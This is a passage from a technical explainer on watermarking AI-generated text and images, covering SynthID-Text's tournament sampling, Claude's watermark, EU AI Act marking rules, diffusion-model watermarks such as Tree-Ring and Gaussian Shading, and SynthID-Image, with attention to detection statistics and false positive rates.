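Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 layers, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Fortunately, the software can calculate the winner's probabilities without drawing any. Let p be a token's probability before a layer, g its score in that layer, and r the combined probability of all tokens with a score of 1. The token can fill either place in a match. If its score is 0, it wins half its matches against other 0s and none against 1s, so its new probability is 2p × ½(1 − r), or p(1 − r). If its score is 1, it wins every match against a 0 and half of those against 1s, which gives 2p × (1 − r +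 ½r), or p(2 − r). *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) combines the two cases in one formula:

new p = p(1 + g − r).

In the soup example, if "cold", "delicious" and half of the remaining tokens score 1, then r = 0.475. One layer then raises "cold" from 0.25 to 0.38 and lowers "hot" from 0.40 to 0.21. The next layer starts from these new probabilities and applies a new list.

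### The average score as a correlation

If we write +1 for a score of 1 and −1 for a score of 0, each list is a set of chips, one for every token in the vocabulary. The text can be written as numbers too: at each position, 1 for the token that appears there and 0 for all the others. Multiplying the two and adding up leaves only the chip of the token that appears, and summing these chips over all positions and layers gives a correlation score. With T tokens and m layers there are N = mT chips. If S of them are +1, then

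z = (2S − N)/√N.

A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 6,000 chips. In unmarked text, the average of these 0s and 1s has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so an average of 0.526 gives a z-score of 4.

This is still the detector used in spread-spectrum radio. It synchronises using the text itself, as with a green list, and replacing one word affects at most five positions, its own and the next four.

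The strength of the mark depends on how often two candidates differ, since a match between "hot" and "hot" gives the watermark nothing to decide. When the candidates differ, at least one of them has a score of 1 three times out of four. When they are the same, the winner's score is a plain coin toss. Two draws produce the same token with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities, so the winner has a 1 with probability

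½ + ¼(1 − Σp²).

| Model's probabilities for the next token | Chance that two candidates differ | Chance that the first-layer score is 1 | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 from the first layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tokens, all about equally likely | nearly 100% | 75% | 64 |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 50% | 62.5% | 256 |
| One token at 99%, the rest spread over many | 2% | 50.5% | 160,000 |

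A single layer is weaker than a green list with δ = 2. When two tokens are equally likely, detection takes 256 tokens with the single layer and 110 with the green list. Using four layers reduces the 256 to about 91. The reduction is less than fourfold because each layer makes the favoured tokens more likely, which leaves less choice for the next. By the fourth layer, the signal is about 70% as strong as in the first. Dathathri and colleagues note that adding layers eventually stops helping.

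A detector can therefore do better by giving the early layers more weight. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a plain average dilutes the strong early signal with the weak later one. But the gain may be small. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), the plain average did about as well as the weighted one, especially when the model's word choices were less predictable. This makes sense because more choice is then left for the later layers.

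### In what sense the text is unchanged

With the scores above, one layer raised "cold" from 0.25 to 0.381. If every score were flipped, r would be 0.525 and "cold" would drop to 0.119. The two results average 0.25, the original probability. This holds for any token, because the factor 1 + g − r and its value with the scores flipped always add up to 2. A list of scores and its flipped version are equally likely, so the model's probabilities are unchanged when averaged over all possible lists. According to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), which restates the original paper's theorems, the result holds for any number of layers.

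So if a model names a capital other than Paris 1% of the time, the tournament keeps that rate at 1% on average, whereas the green list in the earlier example raised it to 2.3%. The proof holds only when each match has two candidates. With three, a single layer would raise the average error rate to about 1.2%. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two candidates, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

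However, these averages are over all possible lists, and a provider with one key always gets the same lists after the same four tokens. As with Aaronson's rule, this could make an answer repetitive. To prevent that, the software records which four-token contexts it has used and leaves the next token unmarked when one recurs. In most of the experiments, it cleared this record after each answer. It may then reach the same contexts and choose the same tokens in two answers to the same question, so the answers tend to be more alike than unmarked ones. Keeping the record for longer would reduce this effect but leave more tokens unmarked and require more storage.

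Google tested whether people notice any difference by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up were 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and thumbs-down were 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

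These results are convincing for ordinary chat, but they might not reveal problems that a user can't see in a single answer, such as a loss of variety between answers. A 30-layer tournament slowed Gemma 7B only slightly, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token, or by 0.57%.

### Detection by length and entropy

To test detection, Dathathri and colleagues asked three open models questions that called for explanations of several sentences. They set the threshold so that 1% of human answers to such questions would exceed it. Marked texts were easier to detect when they were longer or had more entropy. At the same length, the researchers detected more of the texts marked with the tournament than of those marked with Aaronson's rule. The difference was largest when entropy was low.

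They varied the entropy by changing the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words more often when lowered. Suppose that two words have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that two candidates differ drops from 37.5% to 18%, so the first layer needs more than four times as many tokens for the same z-score. More advanced models also tend to assign higher probabilities to their top words, and training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. The watermark may therefore become harder to detect as models improve, unless the texts get longer.

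One remedy is to let the detector return no verdict when the score is unclear. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version that does this, which can keep false positives at 1% and still recognise 95% of the marked texts it judges. Some texts, marked and unmarked, get no verdict. This seems sensible for short passages, since a forced yes or no would hide how little evidence they contain.

Most of these tests used a detector trained on examples to estimate the probability that a text is watermarked. When Sander and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with their own watermark, they used a weighted average and a z-score instead, because the trained detector has no principled threshold that would guarantee, say, at most one false positive in 10,000 documents. One can still set a threshold using unwatermarked texts, as Dathathri and colleagues did, but their sample of about 10,000 human answers is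 too small to set one reliably for a rate that low.

### The mark in Claude

In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic confirms that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and that the key and a few preceding words determine each marked choice. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published the exact settings, so outsiders don't know how many layers Claude uses or how many preceding words affect each choice.

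Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. The comparison fits a fixed secret sequence better than it fits Claude, whose watermark resynchronises a few words after an edit.

The August announcement covered new models, with older ones to follow. By early December 2026, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, including every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2, the newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and several older ones going back to Opus 3. The mark also applies when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Users can't turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The mark contains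 no information about the user.

Six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) come with a warning that their text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p. The last two settings restrict the model to its most likely words, top_k by number and top_p by combined probability. A top_k of 1 leaves only one word, so no watermark based on word choice could work. But Dathathri and colleagues say that the tournament is compatible with any top_k of 2 or more and any temperature above zero. The warning covers every non-default value, so the cause is probably how Anthropic added the mark to these models, not the method itself.

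Even at default settings, some passages carry very little of the mark because the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where the second word has to be "Mathematica". Program code also carries little of the mark, though comments leave more freedom. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the mark can appear only in the corrections, because Claude copies everything else.

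How much this matters depends on the amount of rewriting. Suppose that 64 freely chosen tokens are enough for a z-score of 4, and that copied words carry no signal:

| What Claude did to a text of 1,000 tokens | Tokens that Claude chose | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a few errors | 30 | 0.5 |
| Rewrote about a third | 300 | 4.7 |
| Translated it | 1,000 | 15.8 |

The corrected text would almost always pass as unmarked. The translation would be unmistakable, even though a person had written the original.

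As of early December 2026, the detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check for watermarks in their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people currently have no way to test a text.

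### The European rules behind it

Anthropic added the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an amendment adopted in June gave systems already on the market until 2 December. This probably explains why Anthropic extended the watermark to its older models during the autumn.

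The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives the details of how to do this, which the Act leaves out. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show that their own measures are adequate.

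Images, sound and documents normally need two kinds of mark, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it relies on the watermark alone. The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens because current methods often can't mark them with even basic reliability.

The Code requires providers to measure their error rates on content of different lengths and kinds. The samples must include their own marked output and other content, possibly from other AI systems. It sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised tests exist, providers can use internal ones, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare two watermarks.

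The Code's robustness requirements use the distinction from radio engineering between noise and lost synchronisation. The first group of edits changes content in place, such as compressing an image or swapping a word for a synonym. The second, which the Code calls desynchronisation, includes cropping, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a text back and forth. Detection must withstand both groups as far as technically feasible. That qualification matters a great deal for paraphrased text, because the experiments in the previous section show that a single rewrite can remove most of the signal. Providers must also test against deliberate attempts to remove or copy marks, and the Code encourages them to limit the number of queries to a detector.

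Detectors must normally be free and open to the public. The Code makes a temporary exception for plain text because text watermarks are less reliable and could give misleading results. Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts until better methods become standard. Anthropic's private preview follows this exception closely.

### What a positive result proves

A teacher or editor with a flagged text needs to know how likely it is to be watermarked, which depends on how common watermarked texts are as well as on the detector's false positive rate.

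If 1,000 of 100,000 texts are watermarked, a detector that finds 90% of the watermarked texts flags 900 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 990 of the other 99,000 texts, so only about 48% of the 1,890 flagged texts are watermarked. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, there are about ten false positives, and about 99% of the flagged texts are watermarked.

| Share of texts that are marked | False positive rate 1% | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
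|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The table shows the chance that a flagged text is marked when the detector finds 90% of marked texts. A false positive rate of 1%, the standard in many research papers, is too high for checking texts that are mostly human. Lowering it to one in 10,000 while still finding 90% of marked texts requires only about twice as much text, because the expected z-score has to rise from 3.6 to 5.0.

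The same problem affects a detector that reports a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts reports a 99% probability that a text is marked. The evidence favours a mark by 99 to 1. If only one text in 100 is marked, the odds before the test were 99 to 1 against a mark. The two cancel out, so the true probability is 50%.

Checking a text for several providers' marks raises the risk of a false positive. Ten detectors with different keys, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag almost 10% of unmarked texts. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. One of its options is a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. For text, a signpost would reduce false positives and save time, if it could survive in plain text at all.

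Testing a different text by the same person provides new evidence, while retesting the same text does not. If the two texts have little wording in common, a test with a 1% false positive rate should wrongly flag both in only about 1 in 10,000 cases.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate for its live detector, either in its August explanation or on its help page. Dathathri and colleagues likewise give no rate for a live Google detector. The 1% in their paper is a setting they chose for their experiments. This is a serious gap because people outside the companies can't work out how much a positive result means without the rate. Both companies may well have measured it, as the Code requires, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to publish it.

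Anthropic says that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, a problem that would remain even if the false positive rate were very low. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could write a release itself, have Claude tidy or translate it, and end up with a marked document. The detector would be right to flag the release, since Claude chose many of the words, but it would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote it from scratch.

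In the example with ten false positives, suppose that a third of the 900 correctly flagged texts are human drafts that Claude translated or polished. Someone who treats every flag as proof of machine authorship would be wrong about 310 texts, 300 of which carry genuine marks. A stricter threshold cannot fix this, and a longer text only makes the genuine mark clearer. Anyone judging such a case needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or the writer's account.

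European law doesn't treat a mark as a sign of wrongdoing either. Under Article 50(4), people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest normally have to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore legally publish an article with a strong watermark and no label.

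## Watermarks in the starting noise of image generators

Many image generators make their random choices at the start, whereas a language model makes one at every token. These generators draw thousands of random numbers, called the *starting noise*, and gradually turn them into a picture. Since 2023, several research groups have hidden watermarks in this noise. Their detectors estimate the starting noise from the finished picture and check it for the watermark.

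### Running a diffusion model backwards

These generators are *diffusion models*. In training, a program mixes pictures with random numbers from the bell curve, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. A mixture has the form

x = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a is close to 1 for a nearly clean picture and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, the software solves the equation for the picture, and then it mixes the two estimates again with a slightly larger a. After about 50 steps only a picture is left. A text prompt steers the network's estimates along the way.

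In a widely used version called DDIM, no new randomness enters after the start, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. The process can also be run approximately in reverse, with a slightly smaller a at each step. For example, if a single number is 1.000 at a = 0.5 and the network estimates its noise as 0.80, its picture part is 0.614. Mixing that picture part and noise again with a = 0.6 gives 0.982. On the way back, the network receives 0.982 instead of 1.000, so it may estimate the noise as 0.79. The reverse step then gives 0.999 instead of the original 1.000.

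Such errors build up over 50 steps. The detector also doesn't have the prompt, so it has to use an empty one. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* that the recovered noise is still accurate enough for a watermark. The detector needs the generator's own network, so outsiders can't check a picture unless the provider shares the model or runs the test for them.

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that works on a compressed version of the picture. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, the starting noise is four layers of 64 by 64 numbers, or 16,384 in all.

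### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the frequency plane

The Tree-Ring watermark of Wen and colleagues uses a Fourier transform to express the starting noise as a sum of wave patterns. A 64 by 64 layer of noise gives 4,096 coefficients, which can be arranged in a plane with the broadest waves at the centre. The embedder overwrites the coefficients inside a central circle of radius 10, about 314 of them, with a fixed key and leaves the rest random. It then reverses the transform and generates the picture as usual.

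Rotating a picture rotates its frequency plane by the same angle. Wen and colleagues therefore tried a key made of concentric rings, with one random value per ring, so that a rotation leaves the key unchanged. They compared it with a key of independent random values and a key of zeros.

To test a picture, the detector recovers the noise, transforms it, and compares the coefficients yᵢ inside the circle with the key values kᵢ. The basic score is the average distance |kᵢ − yᵢ|, and a small distance indicates a mark. For a version with a calculable false positive rate, the detector uses

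η = (1/σ²) × Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²,

where σ² is the average of |yᵢ|² inside the circle. Multiplying out the square gives the power of the key, the power of the recovered coefficients, and minus twice their correlation. The key fixes the power of the key, and σ fixes the power of the coefficients. For a given σ, then, a small distance is simply a large correlation.

If the coefficients of an unmarked picture behave like Gaussian noise, η follows a standard distribution, the noncentral chi-squared, so the provider can look up the threshold for any false positive rate. Wen and colleagues say the assumption holds well in practice, and they show a histogram of the values recovered from a natural image. The histogram gives little support for the assumption at very small false positive rates, which depend on the far tail of the distribution. Their tests used 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures and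 went no lower than a false positive rate of 1%.

The table shows the AUC for Stable Diffusion after each kind of damage:

| | Zeros | Random values | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 75 degrees | 0.994 | 0.486 | 0.935 |
| JPEG compression at 25% quality | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cropping and enlarging | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Blurring | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Added noise | 0.877 | 0.972 | 0.944 |

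Rotating the image reduces detection of the random key to chance, as expected from the misalignment, while the rings mostly remain detectable. But the AUC again overstates the detector's performance. Averaged over all the tests, the rings had an AUC of 0.975 but a detection rate of only 69% at a 1% false positive rate.

The rotation result is also in some doubt. A reimplementation of Tree-Ring in *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reached an AUC of 0.965 after blurring but 0.463 after a 75-degree rotation, and changing the model, the sampling method or the layer that held the mark did not help. But *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) applied the same rotation and found that Tree-Ring remained reasonably robust, so the failure may lie in the reimplementation.

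Tree-Ring can't label many users, because its detector has trouble telling different keys apart, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024). The fixed pattern also changes the generator's output slightly but systematically, and attackers can estimate that change by averaging many pictures.

### Gaussian Shading: a message in the signs

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, use all 16,384 numbers and let the code decide only their signs. The embedder works as follows:

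1. It copies a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each number in the noise.
2. It adds to these bits, modulo two, a stream of pseudorandom bits that the cipher ChaCha20 produces from a secret key.
3. It makes each number positive if its scrambled bit is 1 and negative if the bit is 0.
4. It draws the size of each number at random from the bell curve.

Each message bit therefore covers 64 chips, just as each data bit covers many chips in Hershey's radio transmitter. The method is effectively direct-sequence spread spectrum, although Yang and colleagues describe it in cryptographic terms.

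Unlike a watermarked photograph, the starting noise has no host separate from the watermark, because the code sets the sign of every value and only the sizes are random. If the detector recovered all the signs correctly, their correlation with the code would have a z-score of √16,384, or 128, five times that of the 65,535-pixel mark in the first section. A single set of starting noise still looks ordinary, because ordinary noise also has random signs.

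The detector recovers the noise, reads the signs, removes the pseudorandom stream and takes a majority vote over the 64 copies of each bit. It then counts how many of the 256 bits match the expected message. For an unmarked picture, removing the stream turns any pattern of signs into a sequence that looks like coin tosses, so the number of matches averages 128, with a standard deviation of 8. Keeping the false positive rate below one in a million requires at least 167 matches.

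A provider may also give each user a different message and look for the best match. With a million users, the threshold must rise to about 184 matches to keep the same overall false positive rate. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 50,000 ordinary photographs, and the measured false positive rates followed it closely. That sample is too small to confirm rates much below one in 10,000, but the scrambling gives good reason to trust the formula at lower rates.

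At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector found 99.7% of the marked pictures after JPEG compression at 25% quality, and all of them after blurring or after cropping to 60% of the area. Between 97% and 99% of the message bits were still correct. The cropped part presumably stayed where it was, since moving it would have misaligned the code. Yang and colleagues report no rotation test, but Zhu and colleagues ran one and found Gaussian Shading vulnerable, which makes sense because rotation moves the signs to other positions.

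A detector could search for the angle. Trying 360 angles would raise the threshold only modestly, but if it had to invert the picture again at each angle, with 50 steps each time, it would need to run the network 18,000 times.

### What 64 copies are worth

Suppose editing damages a picture so badly that only 60% of the recovered signs are right. On average, 38.4 of the 64 copies of a message bit are then right, with a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 3.9. That average is 6.4 votes, or about 1.6 standard deviations, above a 32–32 tie.

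If the errors are independent, the correct value wins the vote 93.3% of the time and loses 4.0% of the time. The remaining 2.7% are ties, which the detector reads as 0, and half of those are right by luck. The voted bit is therefore correct about 94.6% of the time. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Signs recovered correctly | Voted bits correct | Expected matches out of 256 (threshold 167) |
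|---|---|---|
| 52% | 63% | 160 |
| 55% | 79% | 202 |
| 60% | 95% | 242 |
| 70% | 99.96% | 256 |

Detection is practically certain when 55% of the signs are right, but it mostly fails at 52%. If the message is known in advance, the detector can do better by correlating all 16,384 signs with the scrambled message. When 60% of the signs are right, this gives a z-score of 0.2 × 128, or 25.6, while the 242 matches from voting give 14.3. Voting loses evidence because a bit that wins by 20 votes counts the same as a bit that wins by two.

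### The trouble with one fixed key

If a provider always uses the same message and pseudorandom stream, the starting noise of every picture has the same 16,384 signs. Two ordinary sets of starting noise have a correlation of about zero, while two sets with the same signs have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. Gunn, Zhao and Song show the effect in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* with a prompt for a red rose breaking through a cube of ice, where the flower was always in the same place with Gaussian Shading.

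Yang and colleagues' proof that their method causes no loss of quality covers only one picture at a time, according to Gunn and colleagues. Tests by Yang's team seemed to confirm the proof, but the published code appears to have drawn a new key for every picture in the quality tests. A real service can't easily do that, because its detector would have to know which key to try. In *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) also found faults in the proof and in the handling of keys. They supply a new proof, which requires the scrambled bits to look random even when one key is used for many messages.

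### Noise that looks new every time

Gunn and colleagues solve the problem with a pseudorandom code like the one Christ and Gunn proposed for text. For each picture, the embedder draws a new code of 16,384 signs, in which each parity check covers three positions, and deliberately flips just under 2% of the signs. It draws the sizes from the bell curve, as Gaussian Shading does.

The detector recovers the noise and turns each number into an expected sign between −1 and +1. At the default setting, a recovered value of 2.0 becomes 0.70, but a value of 0.3 becomes only 0.12, because a small number could easily have changed sign. Each check covers three numbers, and the detector multiplies their expected signs. If these are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.12, the product is about 0.06, so the check holds with a probability of about 53%. The detector adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over roughly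 15,800 checks and compares the total with a threshold.

The provider chooses a maximum false positive rate F, and the detector calculates the threshold from F and the recovered values. Gunn and colleagues prove that any picture made independently of the key has a chance of at most F of passing. The key includes random bits that decide whether each check should come out even or odd, so each check on an unmarked picture is equally likely to succeed or fail. Unlike the Tree-Ring formula, the proof requires no assumptions about the noise that the detector recovers.

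Hiding the code greatly reduces the processing gain, as it does in text. If 60% of the signs are right, all 15,800 checks together give a z-score of about 0.9, compared with 25.6 for plain correlation. At 70%, the z-score from the checks rises to about 7, and giving larger values more weight raises it somewhat further. The method therefore works well as long as the inversion is fairly accurate.

In the tests, with F at 1%, JPEG compression at 20% quality lowered detection from 100% to 94% and visibly blurred the pictures. Other attacks, including Gaussian blur, also did not lower detection below 99% without markedly degrading the pictures. Gunn and colleagues did not test cropping or rotation, but both should lower detection because the checks refer to fixed positions.

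To test whether outsiders could notice the mark, Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures it was right half the time, no better than guessing, though it learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. This is strong evidence that casual observers can't detect the mark, but it isn't a guarantee, because a brute-force search can find a three-position check in roughly 16,384², or 270 million, steps. For real secrecy, they recommend checks on seven positions. With these checks, the detector still finds the mark in unaltered pictures but tolerates less damage.

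*Gaussian Shading++* (2025) combines the two designs. A pseudorandom code carries a 32-bit seed, which the detector uses to unscramble a message stored as in Gaussian Shading. Repeated pictures no longer share the same signs in their starting noise, and the message keeps its strong protection. However, the detector can recover the message only if it reads the seed correctly.

### Recovering every bit

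A few wrong bits among the 256 hardly affect detection. But a provider may want to store a licence or a date that anyone with the key can read without consulting a database, and then a single wrong bit can change the meaning. *Gaussian Shannon* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses an error-correcting code to expand the 256 bits to 1,024, and stores 16 copies of the result in the 16,384 signs instead of 64 copies of the original bits. The detector first tries to decode each copy separately. If none of them decodes, it takes a vote over the 16 copies and decodes the result.

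Suppose 65% of the signs are right. Voting over 64 copies makes each bit correct 99.3% of the time, but all 256 bits are correct in only about 16% of pictures. Voting over 16 copies leaves 11% of the 1,024 bits wrong, which the error-correcting code should usually repair.

Zhang and colleagues damaged marked pictures in seven ways, including compression, blurring and resizing, and report these averages for one version of Stable Diffusion:

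| | Detected, one false positive in a million | All 256 bits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 99.9% | 38.1% |
| Pseudorandom code | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian Shannon | 100% | 96.5% |

The reported detection rate for the pseudorandom code may be too low. It almost equals the rate of perfect decoding, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested for the watermark with the decoder, which tolerates less damage than the detector. Gaussian Shannon recovers messages exactly much more often than Gaussian Shading, without extra noise or training. However, it may fail after severe geometric distortion, and pictures with the same message and key presumably share the signs of their starting noise, as in Gaussian Shading.

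### Marking the finished picture instead

*Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) adds the watermark when the image is almost finished, rather than in the starting noise. Each user has a secret list of 100 pairs of pixels, and each bit of the user's code decides which pixel in a pair must be brighter. The software adjusts the compressed picture until the pairs are in the right order, while keeping the image looking much the same. The detector needs only the picture and the list, so it doesn't have to run the diffusion model backwards.

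Changes in brightness, contrast and gamma preserve the order of pixel values, and the detector still found every watermarked picture after them. Pautov and colleagues also prove that added noise can't reverse the order of two pixels unless it changes at least one of them by at least half the difference between them. JPEG compression at 50% quality cut detection to 45%. Embedding is also slow, taking 700 rounds of adjustment for each picture.

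The detector accepts a picture if at most 25 or at least 75 of the 100 bits are wrong. The upper range catches photographic negatives, in which every pair is reversed. An unmarked picture has about a 6 in 10 million chance of matching a particular user. Checking it against 10,000 users, as Pautov and colleagues do, raises the chance of a false match to as much as 1 in 180.

The basic version could not be detected after small rotations or shifts, so Pautov and colleagues added two more copies of the code. One is in frequency values that a shift leaves unchanged, and the other is in the Fourier–Mellin transform, which watermark designers had proposed in the 1990s to resist rotation. The extra copies raised detection from zero to 96% after shifts and to 49% after rotations of up to 10 degrees, but lowered it from 72% to 56% after JPEG compression. These figures cover only pictures in which the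 embedding had worked well.

### Reversed and copied noise

An attacker with a similar diffusion model can alter a watermarked picture until its recovered noise points in the opposite direction. When Zhu and colleagues tried this attack on Gaussian Shading, the AUC fell to zero, meaning every attacked picture scored lower than every unmarked one. Such extremely low scores are also evidence of a watermark, but an ordinary detector flags only high ones.

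The two-sided detector of Zhu and colleagues measures the distance to both the pattern and its negative and uses the smaller distance. For a false positive rate of one in a million, the second comparison raises the threshold only from 4.75 to about 4.9 standard deviations. On their own watermark, a variant of Tree-Ring, two-sided detection raised the AUC after this attack from 0.71 to 0.82, but it found only 18% of the attacked pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker who knows about the second comparison can stop the attack halfway, when the noise matches neither the pattern nor its negative.

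Forgery can be even easier. The attacker estimates the starting noise of one marked picture, then alters an unmarked picture until its estimated starting noise matches. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the copied noise already contains a valid code. In the tests, every such forgery passed the Gaussian Shading detector, and 73% passed the Tree-Ring detector. A pseudorandom code doesn't obviously prevent this copying either, although Gunn and colleagues say an extension of their scheme could.

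Zhu and colleagues respond by varying the pattern's position, and the step at which the software inserts it, according to the picture's content. A forged picture with different content then usually has the pattern in the wrong place. None of these forgeries passed, but 37% passed when the attacker used a different forgery method. Generation also takes longer because the software must first make an unmarked picture to determine the content. The tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, and the attackers didn't know the watermarking method, so the results don't show how well it would withstand someone who did.

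Forged noise may be detectable. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) finds that attacked pictures don't end up close to either genuine marked pictures or unmarked ones. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes comparing the recovered noise with the original marked noise before checking the watermark. This comparison can reveal a forgery because the forger's model differs from the provider's, which distorts the copied noise. The provider has to store the starting noise of its pictures or be able to reconstruct it, much as the detector of Cox and colleagues needed the original picture.

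## SynthID-Image, and experiments on removing image watermarks

A watermark in the starting noise ties the detector to one generator, because the detector has to run that generator backwards. Google has many image and video models and keeps replacing them, so it marks the finished image instead. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google announced in August 2023 and applies to all of its AI-generated images.

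### A trained encoder and detector

SynthID-Image replaces the fixed code and the correlator with two neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and returns an almost identical one that carries the mark. The detector takes any picture and returns a score. Google trains them on pairs of marked and unmarked pictures, which the software first distorts by, say, compressing or rotating them. Training looks for an encoder f and a detector g that minimise the average of

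ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

over many pictures x and distortions τ, while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 for marked and −1 for unmarked, and d measures how different two pictures look. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible.

As in the radio method, the detector reduces a faint change in the picture to one score and compares it with a threshold. But it doesn't have to search for the right alignment, because it has learned from many distorted examples to recognise a mark that has moved. There is also no fixed code to write down, because the encoder's change depends on the picture, and training penalises marks that would still work if copied to a different picture.

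Marking the finished picture lets one detector cover every model and avoids the slow inversion that starting-noise watermarks need. Detection speed matters because Google expects websites to check most of the pictures people share, so the detector will run far more often than the encoder.

The drawback is that the encoder has to alter the picture. Google's staff compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was for them to succeed between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close to chance. Outside raters, who looked for flaws in single pictures, found that SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, added fewer visible flaws than any of seven other watermarks. Nearly uniform pictures are especially hard to mark invisibly, and Google can choose to leave them unmarked.

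SynthID-O hides a 136-bit message in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. To test how well it survives editing, Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 photographs through 30 kinds of distortion, with thresholds set for an average false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of marked pictures that the detectors found:

| | SynthID-O | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| All distortions, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
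| All distortions, greatest strength | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Geometric distortions, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.0% |
| Several distortions combined, greatest strength | 98.1% | 56.0% |

The geometric result is impressive, because a shift of one pixel can defeat a simple correlator. But Google chose the distortions and had presumably trained SynthID-O on them, and the designers of the other watermarks may not have trained theirs on the same distortions.

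### A threshold without a formula

Many watermark designers calculate their false positive rate by treating the bits from an unmarked picture as coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues distrust such formulas, because tests on an earlier trained watermark showed that its bits did not behave like fair coins. They measure the rate instead, by running the detector on n unmarked pictures and comparing each new picture with them:

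p = (1 + the number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If n is 99,999 and 49 of the unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, then p is 50/100,000, or 0.0005. The new picture therefore passes a test with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used the same formula for text, but with random keys, so their guarantee holds for any text. With pictures, the guarantee holds only if the new pictures resemble those in the collection, so it might fail on a website full of medical scans, for example. A false positive rate of one in a million again requires about a million comparisons.

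A second p-value compares the new score with the scores of marked pictures to show whether it is unusually low. The detector can return no decision when the score is normal for both marked and unmarked pictures, or for neither.

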